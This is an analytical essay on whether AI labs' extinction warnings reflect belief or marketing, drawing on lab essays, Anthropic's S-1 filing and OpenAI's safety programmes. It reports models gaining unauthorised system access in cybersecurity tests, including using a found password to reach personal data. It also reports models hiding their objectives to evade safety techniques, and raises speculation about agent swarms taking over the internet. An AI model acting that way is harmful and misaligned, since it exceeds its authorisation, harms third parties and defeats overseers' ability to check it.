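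Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw his reply as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

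The best versions of the marketing argument do not accuse anyone of lying. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour grants that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but argues that their warnings still present the labs' work as supremely important and worth unprecedented investment. Serazio, a professor of communication, calls the warnings part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", and accepts that they may also be true. In his view, companies valued so highly have to be selling something immensely powerful, because otherwise it is unclear what investors are paying for.

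Reporting by the Associated Press gives this argument some support. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) says the two companies treated Coxon's post as a chance to advertise their safety efforts, just when they needed capital. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the agency that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers, such as military systems that already use AI to kill people. Anthropic answered that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

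The argument that these warnings are marketing is disputed mainly by pointing to what the staff believe. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, as saying that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. This could mean that the people who know most are the most afraid, but senior employees probably also own the most shares, so they may gain the most if the warnings work as marketing.

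Coxon's more telling claim is that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private. If they were exaggerating the danger to raise the company's value, they should sound more afraid in public. This is one man's testimony, but Marcus (2026), a prominent sceptic, gives it some weight. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he rejects the extinction forecast but thinks Coxon can presumably report what people at the two labs believe.

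The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Coxon's denial that the warnings were a stunt is about intent, while Seymour and Serazio mostly argue about effects. It is still unclear what the companies, as opposed to their employees, intended. Seymour describes Hubinger's post as officially sanctioned. If it was, a company with a financial interest allowed it, and we can infer little about the company's reasons from Hubinger's sincerity.

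### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

Many people outside the labs give the same warning. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, has put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Coxon's case is less clear. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. But he still holds equity in OpenAI, so a warning that made the whole industry look powerful could in principle benefit him.

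Some outsiders who warn of danger may want attention, but probably not all of them do, and some of the labs' own researchers probably hold the same belief for the same reasons. Many people evidently warn simply because they believe the danger is real, so a warning from a lab employee is weak evidence of a financial motive.

The warnings are also older than the companies. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces the main argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about machines that design better machines, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that it was "demonstrably false" to call the danger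 a corporate publicity stunt, according to openparliament.ca, but he conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

This history shows that the labs didn't invent the idea of the danger, but they could still be making use of it. The timing of their warnings doesn't settle whether they are. Altman's September 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction, and two years later he was warning the public again. By then OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, but its models had also become far more capable and had started breaking into other people's computers, so either commercial interest or greater danger could explain the renewed warnings.

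### Industries that hide their dangers

Companies usually play down the harm their products do. Kayser-Bril recounts how US cigarette executives met in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. The nuclear industry has always minimised the risk of catastrophe. Kayser-Bril concludes that AI companies have found a radically new strategy.

The comparison with the nuclear industry can also support the opposite conclusion. If predicting catastrophe were good for business, nuclear companies would probably have started doing it decades ago. Most technology companies have not tried it either. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called such fears overhyped in 2018. The critics could reply that warnings help only companies that sell themselves as careful, which would explain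 why Anthropic warns more than Meta. That is plausible, but the theory would then apply only to those companies, not to the whole industry.

A better comparison separates present harms from distant ones. Smokers who already had cancer could sue, but nobody can sue over an extinction that has not happened. If the labs' statements followed their interests, the labs would say a lot about distant harms and little about present ones. Their record is mixed, since OpenAI and Anthropic announced their models' break-ins themselves, but OpenAI failed to disclose the German wiki incident.

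### The Pentagon dispute

A costly signal is informative because an insincere sender would lose too much by sending it. The costliest safety stance so far may be the one Anthropic took against the US Department of Defense. The company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

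The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, and that Anthropic had asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

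The dispute seriously weakens the view that Anthropic's safety talk is only talk, because the company could have avoided it by dropping its two conditions. The dispute also weakens Shoker's complaint, at least as it applies to Anthropic, since the company was fighting over present military uses.

However, the dispute is weak evidence of whether Anthropic believes that AI could kill everyone, because the company's conditions concerned weapons and surveillance. Anthropic may also not have expected such a severe response when it first asked for the assurances, and a loss is evidence of commitment only if the company expected it. Its refusal to back down afterwards is better evidence. Even then, standing up to the Pentagon may have won it customers and recruits, and a lab that cared only about its reputation would also have held out if it expected to gain more than it lost. Amodei's essays on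 slowing AI development raise the same problem, because a delay also costs money and earns praise.

### When a pledge separates a careful lab from a careless one

An invented example shows what makes a pledge informative. Suppose outsiders cannot tell which of two labs is careful and which is careless. Each lab considers pledging to let an independent auditor test every new model, and to delay release by three months if the model fails. Each delay costs $1 billion in lost sales. The careful lab's models fail one time in ten, and the careless lab's fail half the time. On average, the pledge costs the careful lab $100 million per model and the careless lab $500 million.

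Now suppose that outsiders who believe a lab is careful bring it an extra $300 million per model, as customers, recruits or lenders. The careful lab comes out $200 million ahead by pledging. The careless lab would end up $200 million behind, so it stays silent, and outsiders can rely on the pledge. In general, this works when

(careful lab's failure rate × cost of delay) < reward for being believed < (careless lab's failure rate × cost of delay).

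The careful lab profits here from a pledge it intends to keep, so a pledge can be both a costly signal and a promissory resource.

A larger reward can make the pledge worthless as a signal. If an approaching stock market listing raises the value of looking careful to $600 million, the careless lab also gains from pledging, by $100 million. Investors then learn less from a pledge, just when they most want to know which lab is careful. Making the delay more expensive helps only up to a point. If it cost $4 billion, the careful lab would pay $400 million on average for a $300 million reward, so neither lab would pledge. Rosenstock likewise notes that expensive signals may be incompatible with competitive success.

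Weak enforcement has a similar effect to a larger reward. Suppose the careless lab pledges but releases its failed models anyway, with a 20 percent chance each time of getting caught and losing $1 billion in business. Its average cost is 0.5 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $100 million, the same as the careful lab pays to keep its word. With the original reward of $300 million, both labs now pledge. Only a chance of getting caught above 60 percent would deter the careless one. The maximum fine of $1 million under California's SB 53 would add at most $500,000 to its average cost.

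Warnings differ from pledges because a careless lab can say that AI might kill everyone about as easily as a careful one can. Such statements, which game theorists call cheap talk, can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. In Rosenstock's simplest example, one person sees how a coin landed and tells another, and both receive a reward if the listener guesses correctly. A lab that is raising money has less reason to be frank with its investors, so it is worth comparing its public warnings with the risks it discloses in its securities filings.

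The table compares four explanations for labs' warnings and pledges. "Promissory use" means making such statements for the benefits they bring. Several explanations can apply to one lab, or to different people within it.

| Explanation | When warnings and pledges appear | What the lab does when they become expensive | How other people and labs behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | When the evidence of danger grows, even if the speaker has nothing to sell | Keeps warning, though it may go on building if it fears a worse rival | Informed outsiders and former employees give similar warnings |
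| Cheap talk | Whenever they cost nothing | Softens or drops them | Careful and careless labs say much the same things |
| Costly signalling | When outsiders can check whether the lab keeps its word | Pays the cost, as long as being believed is worth more | Careless labs decline to make the same pledge |
| Promissory use | Around fundraising, hiring and lawmaking, and more about distant dangers than present ones | Continues only while the gains exceed the cost | Labs that gain nothing from looking careful stay silent or deny the danger |

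## Text analysis: essays for the public and filings for investors

If labs choose their words to benefit themselves, they are likely to describe the same danger differently to different readers. A chief executive who posts an essay on a personal website can speculate with little legal risk. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its dangers to investors, who can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic has now produced both kinds of text.

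Scholars have mostly studied the essays, often as examples of a sociotechnical imaginary. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. It means a vision of a desirable future, reached through technology, that an institution backs and performs in public. Unlike a forecast, an imaginary includes a view of how people ought to live. It also depends on who is speaking. Governments and investors may start to plan for AI curing most diseases if the head of a company building the AI predicts it, rather than an anonymous blogger.

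### Four moves in two essays

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Emilio Barkett compares two such visions. Sam Altman's "The Intelligence Age," published on September 23, 2024, is about a thousand words long. "Machines of Loving Grace," which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the following month, is about ten times as long. Barkett studied how the two men argue, not whether their predictions are right, and found that both use the same four rhetorical moves.

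Barkett uses the term "self-exemption" for disclaiming the role of prophet and then taking it. Amodei begins by saying he had long avoided writing about AI's benefits because he did not want to sound like a propagandist and disliked AI leaders who write like prophets "leading their people to salvation". He then predicts that AI could prevent Alzheimer's disease, eliminate most cancer, double the human lifespan and secure a lasting victory for liberal democracy. Barkett argues that this differs from a careful writer's disclaimer because a real hedge makes the later claims more modest, and Amodei's doesn't. Altman is a weaker example because Barkett cites only his remark that the story will not be entirely positive, which admits a risk but doesn't disclaim the role of prophet.

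"Teleological naturalization" means presenting people's choices as the natural course of history. Altman puts the Intelligence Age at the end of a sequence that runs from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages. He sums up the research as "deep learning worked", which leaves out the rival methods and the investors' bets. Amodei describes humanity as "already headed" toward democracy and the rule of law, with AI getting it there sooner. Barkett thinks this framing makes opponents of AI look out of date in Altman's essay and morally mistaken in Amodei's. Both men leave more room for choice than this reading allows. Amodei writes "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and Altman includes "human will" among the things that pave the way.

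In a "qualified acknowledgment", the writer admits a problem but doesn't let it affect the conclusion. Altman concedes that AI will change jobs, then observes that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei goes further and lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, and says he is open to 1,000 years. Barkett fairly objects that these figures look calculated, though no model produced them. But if the five limits are the reason Amodei's main guess is a tenfold speed-up and not a hundredfold one, they do affect his conclusion and so pass Barkett's test for a real hedge.

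The remaining move, "implicit indispensability", makes a company seem necessary without advertising it. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or obligations to investors, and Amodei's names Anthropic only twice. The word "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the people building AI. Since neither essay describes another way to get the cures, readers may conclude that the labs have to build the technology. Barkett's reading is plausible but seems hard to disprove, because Barkett could also have called it promotion if Amodei had praised Anthropic on every page.

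Barkett argues that two competitors with such different personalities had good reason to sound different, so the structure they share must come partly from their position as heads of leading labs. Two essays are weak evidence for this. Both are hopeful pieces in the same genre, published weeks apart, so some of the similarity comes from how Barkett chose them. Barkett accepts that imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of it, and suggests studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next. Meta would be a useful test because it rarely presents itself as the careful lab. If Mark Zuckerberg's essays contain the same four moves, the moves are probably common to technology promotion in general.

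Barkett also admits that close reading cannot show how audiences react. It can show that Amodei's essay presents him as a guide to humanity's future, but not whether any readers came to see him that way.

Barkett accepts that such essays help keep valuations high and regulators friendly, but argues that they can also give their writers authority they did not have before. If a company head writes about civilisation for long enough, legislators may begin to consult them about it. Barkett therefore doubts that ordinary disclosure rules would be enough, and wants labs to have to appear in public as businesses with interests of their own. A share offering comes close to forcing them to do so.

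### Promises too distant to check

Excitement about a new technology usually fades when the technology disappoints. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain why excitement about artificial general intelligence (AGI) has not faded. AGI usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. A company that makes a narrow promise, such as a new kind of insulin, will struggle to recover if the product fails. "Deep hype" involves a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which is almost impossible to check in the present and so can attract money for much longer.

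Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise of AGI. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it will be used for, when it will arrive and what it will be worth. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. The vagueness of the term leaves room for surprising definitions. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI as a system that generates at least $100 billion in profits.

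Belsunces Gonçalves calls extinction a "wishful worry", the historian David Brock's term for a problem that would be nice to have compared with the ones we actually have. Belsunces Gonçalves and Kayser-Bril both argue that talk of extinction makes technology leaders look like guardians of the future and distracts from present harms. Altman's OpenAI helps create the need to prove identity in a world full of AI, and he also co-founded Worldcoin, which offers a way to do so.

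The paper is mainly theoretical. It draws on "a series of statements and documents" without specifying how many or how Belsunces Gonçalves chose them. It also wrongly places an open letter of March 2023 six days after a Senate hearing held that May. The error matters because the paper makes an argument about how such events influence one another.

The concept is useful, but it covers fewer promises than Belsunces Gonçalves suggests, because several of the paper's examples have dates. In 2011 DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave even odds of AGI by 2028, and in 2025 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said AGI would begin to happen in 2030. People will be able to check these forecasts, as they could OpenAI's promise of a research intern. The promise of permanent abundance is a better example of deep hype because nobody has said when it would count as broken. The paper's claim that AGI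 is not rooted in scientific progress has also become hard to defend now that OpenAI has built that intern.

### Hype that labs did not write

People outside the labs also write about AI in this way. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) studies how ChatGPT became a sensation, using material from November 2022 to August 2024: the websites of six chatbots, the public statements of 17 prominent technology figures and 86 New York Times articles.

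Bareis found four ingredients of AI hype. Companies let people treat chatbots as sources of knowledge, and an early ChatGPT page invited users to ask it anything. The chatbots' strange behaviour then fascinated users and reporters, as when Microsoft's Bing urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. The press also portrayed the companies' rivalry as a battle. Finally, in 2023, open letters called for a pause in AI training and compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

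The battle metaphor is the most surprising of these because the Times used it more than the executives did. A newspaper can evidently make an industry look more exciting on its own. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told the paper that he sometimes became concerned when people used the word "race".

Bareis argues that the open letters drew enormous attention to chatbots and silenced questions about who controls the models and the data. The study gives good evidence of what people wrote but weaker evidence of how their writing affected others. Bareis calls the apocalyptic story psychologically very effective but did not study any readers. Bareis also defines hype as opportunistic exaggeration, which makes bad motives part of the definition, so the study cannot show which of the 17 figures, who include Geoffrey Hinton as well as Altman and Elon Musk, were sincere.

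One of the study's own examples fits badly with the idea that such warnings serve the companies. A group behind one of the open letters helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing and made large AI companies legally liable. Big technology companies may have enjoyed the attention the warnings brought, but they lobbied against the bill that followed, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

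The idea of an AI catastrophe also appears in academic journals. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries. After they removed duplicates and papers not mainly about the subject, 81 peer-reviewed papers remained, and at least two of the three researchers read each one. Almost none of the papers discussed what a runaway AI would depend on, such as chips, investment and political conditions. Many gave probabilities or dates, which Bareis and colleagues think make guesses look objective.

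Bareis and colleagues' finding about missing conditions is fairly solid, because anyone can check it against the same 81 papers. But it reveals little about the labs, since the sample leaves out company texts and the blogs and books where much of this debate takes place. They also write that powerful companies promote AGI to raise their own value, which may be true but isn't a finding from the 81 papers.

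*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) compares 31 prominent English-language texts about AI, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. Thirteen were by enthusiasts, ten by "catastrophists" and five by critics of both, while three presented several views. Enthusiasts and catastrophists both wrote about humanity as a whole, although AI will help some people and hurt others. Both also described fast, unprecedented change that required immediate action. The catastrophists in particular often wrote as if AI were developing by itself, which hides the people who decide to build it.

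On economics, the enthusiasts wanted free competition, while the catastrophists wanted regulation, mainly to prevent extinction and not to protect workers. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues worry that if AI seems to develop on its own, voters can only react to it. They picked texts for their prominence, so their numbers don't measure how common each view is. Their technical objections have also become less convincing. For example, they doubted AI's abilities partly because GPT-4 did worse on programming problems that appeared after its training.

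These critics disagree about what is wrong with talk about AI. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues complain that it creates false certainty, while Belsunces Gonçalves says it depends on uncertainty. Both can be right about a writer who is sure that AI will change everything but vague about when. But if critics count both confidence and doubt as signs of hype, they will accuse even honest forecasters of it.

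### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic made public its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic warns investors on the cover that it may not always put them first. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance their financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose, to develop advanced AI responsibly for "the long-term benefit of humanity".

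This duty allows Anthropic to give up profit for safety but doesn't specify how much, so the amount depends largely on who does the balancing. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. The co-founders will hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

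Most of what Anthropic tells investors about danger is in the "risk factors" section of its filing, which lists what could hurt the business. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that this section has 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's section is 93 pages long, while that of SpaceX, which owns xAI, is 38.

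The length of a company's section is a poor measure of how dangerous its technology is. Meta had a simpler business when it went public as Facebook in 2012. Quantinuum's section is more than two-thirds as long as Anthropic's, although nobody considers its computers a threat to civilisation. Many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary matters, such as keeping staff and complying with regulations.

Anthropic's warnings about its own product are unusual. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also warns that misbehaving models could undermine its safety research, which models increasingly carry out. Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure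 their alignment. Anthropic also says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

Anthropic also reports incidents that have already happened. According to Mills, four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

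In the filing, Anthropic links safety to sales through its reputation. It warns that if its models improve faster than its safeguards, the result could be accidents, new regulation or "reputational harm". A company known for caution has more to lose from such harm. The State of AI, an industry website, argues that willingness to name the danger has been part of Anthropic's brand and set it apart from competitors. If customers choose Claude partly for that reason, a serious accident would make Anthropic less distinct from OpenAI.

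But a company can also lose customers by being cautious. Anthropic warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could damage its reputation however the courts rule, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. So the company tells investors that it could lose business either by being too careless or by holding to its safety conditions.

### What changes between the essays and the filing

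The investor filing repeats much of the essay's message. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders say that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good". The filing also includes a warning about high-tech surveillance states, which reflects Amodei's concern about authoritarian governments. Mowshowitz describes much of the filing as Anthropic "playing the hits" for investors.

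The warnings about catastrophe, however, are softer in the filing. In September Amodei said AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. The corresponding passage Ortutay quotes from the filing says only that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", with no date or mention of the internet. Amodei has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, but the passages Nolan and Ortutay quote give no probability.

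The filing also makes it less clear who is afraid. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes Anthropic's Evan Hubinger as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". In the filing, Anthropic acknowledges concern about existential risk even "within our organization", which could mean a few worried employees or most of the leadership. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. By Nolan's account, the danger is greatest if someone misuses AI, turns it into a weapon or lets it act with too much autonomy, a description that could include Anthropic but doesn't have to.

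Amodei's essay describes the future without discussing business or competitors, but Anthropic tells investors in its filing that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. Hubinger has said publicly that current models pose little risk and that he most fears superintelligence arising from this same process.

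Reporters and Mowshowitz had opposite impressions of the filing. Nolan called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company planning to go public, while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". They were using different standards, since the filing is extreme compared with those of other companies but mild compared with what Anthropic's staff had said a month earlier.

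In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic claimed a great mission in its investor filing but tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and even played down how much it would give up for safety. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that labs advertise by frightening people. If talk of extinction attracted investors, Anthropic should have emphasized it there. A weaker version of the claim could still be true, since investors had already heard the public warnings and Anthropic did not need to repeat them. Lawyers might also have softened the language regardless of what the executives wanted.

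### Why a risk factor is not a promise

Under US law, investors can sue a company if its registration statement misstates or leaves out something important, and they generally don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them. If the company warned them beforehand, it can argue that they knew the risk when they bought. Congress gave companies some extra protection for their forecasts in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so companies going public rely heavily on written warnings. Leaving out a danger might cost Anthropic billions of dollars and including it takes only a paragraph, so a long list of risks is weak evidence that the company expects any particular one of them.

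Protection from lawsuits can't be Anthropic's only reason for mentioning extinction, because extinction would leave nobody to sue. The same warning does help protect the company from lawsuits over smaller disasters. Amodei, its chief executive, had also publicly put the odds that AI would destroy humanity as high as one in four, so Anthropic could hardly leave extinction out of a list of risks. His earlier statements may have created an obligation, but only to disclose the risk.

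Unlike a safety commitment, a risk factor describes what might happen without saying what the lab will do about it. Anthropic warns that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safeguards, but the warning does not include a promise to stop and wait if that happens. It helps protect the company if it carries on, because shareholders will have little ground to claim they weren't told. People who accept a promise can demand that the lab keep it, but a risk factor reduces what they can demand. At the time of the filing, Mowshowitz read Anthropic as saying that it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did.

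The most informative disclosures are about events that have already occurred. US appeals courts have allowed investors to sue companies that described a problem as possible when it had already happened, which probably helps explain why Anthropic wrote about its models' break-ins in such detail. Anthropic is brief about extinction and specific about recent failures, the reverse of what one would expect from a company that uses distant dangers to distract people from present ones. But because it was writing under the threat of lawsuits, this shows more about what liability can make a lab disclose than about what the lab would have chosen to say.

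A prospectus from OpenAI would be a useful comparison. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that lawyers at Cooley and Wachtell were working on OpenAI's offering documents in September 2026. If OpenAI describes existential risk in much the same words as Anthropic, the wording probably reflects legal caution more than either company's beliefs. If OpenAI says much less, even though Altman has warned of the same danger since 2015, Anthropic's warnings probably reflect its own convictions or its brand.

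## Case histories: research programmes launched on a promise

AI labs have launched safety research programmes with goals, deadlines and promised resources. Four of these have enough of a public record to follow from their announcement onwards: OpenAI's Superalignment team, OpenAI's later plan for an automated AI researcher, research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind into what happens inside models, and Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap.

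One clear failure is enough to show that a public promise does not always bind the lab that makes it. But four cases are too few to show how often labs keep such promises, and these four are well known because the labs publicised them or because they ended in a public quarrel. A lab could close a dozen minor projects without outsiders noticing.

Expectations can also easily get too much credit. Researchers change direction when an experiment fails or a better method turns up, and would do so even if nobody had promised anything.

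### A fifth of OpenAI's computing

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year deadline for solving the core technical problems and dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (computing power, mostly specialised chips) to the work. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and admitted that nobody knew how to stop it going rogue.

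Their plan was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on an enormous scale so that AI would do most of the remaining work. Because the first such researcher would have to be trustworthy, the team intended to use AI to help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside a model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI said that solving the problem included convincing the wider machine learning and safety community that it was solved. This standard was unusually demanding because it gave outsiders a say.

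OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit, telling successful machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch". According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said that most of the company's existing alignment team had moved to the new one, so the new team was partly the old one renamed. He also said that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

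OpenAI apparently never gave the team the computing power it had promised. Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team for the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, and all of them said it never got close to that share. OpenAI gave the team part of the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

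Part of the trouble was that nobody had specified what a fifth meant. One source said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year. The first would give the team four times as much computing as the second. The South China Morning Post instead read the pledge as a fifth of the computing OpenAI had secured "over the next four years", which could include chips it had not yet bought.

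OpenAI could have kept its promise as written while devoting a shrinking share of its computing to safety. Suppose, using invented figures, that it had 100 units of computing in July 2023 and doubled its supply every year. A fifth of the original supply is 20 units, which would be 10 percent of the total after one year and 2.5 percent after three. If the promise had covered a fifth of the growing supply instead, it would have required 160 units by the end of the third year.

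The company had also pledged the computing to the problem rather than to the team, and said it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could have argued that work elsewhere counted towards the total. In terms of the promise–requirement cycle, the promise was put on the agenda and given a budget heading and two leaders, but nobody turned it into a requirement for a set number of chips by a set date, so the team's managers could turn down each request for computing without openly breaking the pledge.

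In May 2024 Sutskever left, and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and described the company's approach. Kahn read it as putting much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future models safe.

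There is little sign that the team's line of research had failed, although that reply might suggest it had. Ten months is a short trial for a four-year programme, and the team's best-known experiments succeeded. Internal politics better explains why the programme ended. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to computing got worse after Altman returned. Without Sutskever, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of computing from the beginning, in which case the boardroom fight could have worsened the shortage but not caused it.

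All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people who lose a fight over resources may remember the refusals better than the approvals. Still, they agreed on the main point, and OpenAI could rebut them if they are wrong by publishing how much computing power the team received. Van Lente found that expectations protected a research project at Akzo, but a publicly announced expectation did not protect the project at OpenAI for even a year.

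### From an alignment researcher to a research intern

OpenAI kept the idea of automating research after the team ended. Altman set goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. He called these goals only "plausible", but Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, reports that he also described them as the "core thrust of our research program".

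In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher solely to work on alignment. By 2026, it wanted a system that would advance AI research in general, and argued that the system could also do safety research. Such a system may help solve alignment, but it also speeds up work on the models that need aligning.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, tried to address this problem in "An Alien Mind", an essay he published on the day the company announced it had reached the intern goal. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, quotes him as saying that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is "the need to build defensive systems". Kahn calls this circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument has some force if criminals or careless rivals will have powerful models anyway, but much less if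 the danger comes from the lab's own models. Pachocki seems to see the difficulty, because he also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

Unlike the promise of a fifth of the computing, the intern goal was eventually defined. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the project as the company's "North Star". By then, an intern meant a system that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days. OpenAI used the same standard when it announced success in September. Because the company had settled on the definition about six months earlier, it is unlikely to have chosen it to fit the result.

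OpenAI met the goal. Its AI agents had overtaken its human researchers in total working time only in the summer of 2026. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and a tenth used more than $7,000. One team stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments because so few people came. Between January and July, agents also became more successful at tasks of several lengths, though OpenAI used another AI system to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

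Those figures don't measure how much faster the research was going, as OpenAI acknowledged. Researchers ran more experiments per person than ever before, but they also had far more computing power than in 2025. As agents take over the easier tasks, the harder ones take up more of people's time and slow everything else down.

It is harder to say whether the date made any difference. Use of agents rose steeply in the last three months before the deadline, perhaps because people were hurrying to meet it, or perhaps because better models had arrived. OpenAI never fell visibly behind, so nobody could see whether it would have moved people and computing to catch up. The technology may deserve more credit than the date. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, a year before OpenAI's target for a full researcher. OpenAI's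 published dates were evidently not necessary for such progress. Van Lente might answer that his theory predicts that rivals will hurry towards the same goal.

The promise has been useful to OpenAI in any case. On September 29, Altman told developers at the company's annual event that it now had its AI research intern (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). Meeting that deadline makes the next one, for a full researcher, more believable, but perhaps not by much. A full researcher would have to choose its own questions, and in August high-level planning was still only a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents produced.

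### Reading a model's mind

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them step by step. Researchers can see every number but mostly don't know what the numbers mean. Interpretability is the attempt to find out. Its most ambitious form, mechanistic interpretability, tries to identify the components of a trained network and explain how they work together. This is appealing for safety because someone who could read a model's internal workings might notice when its answers are misleading.

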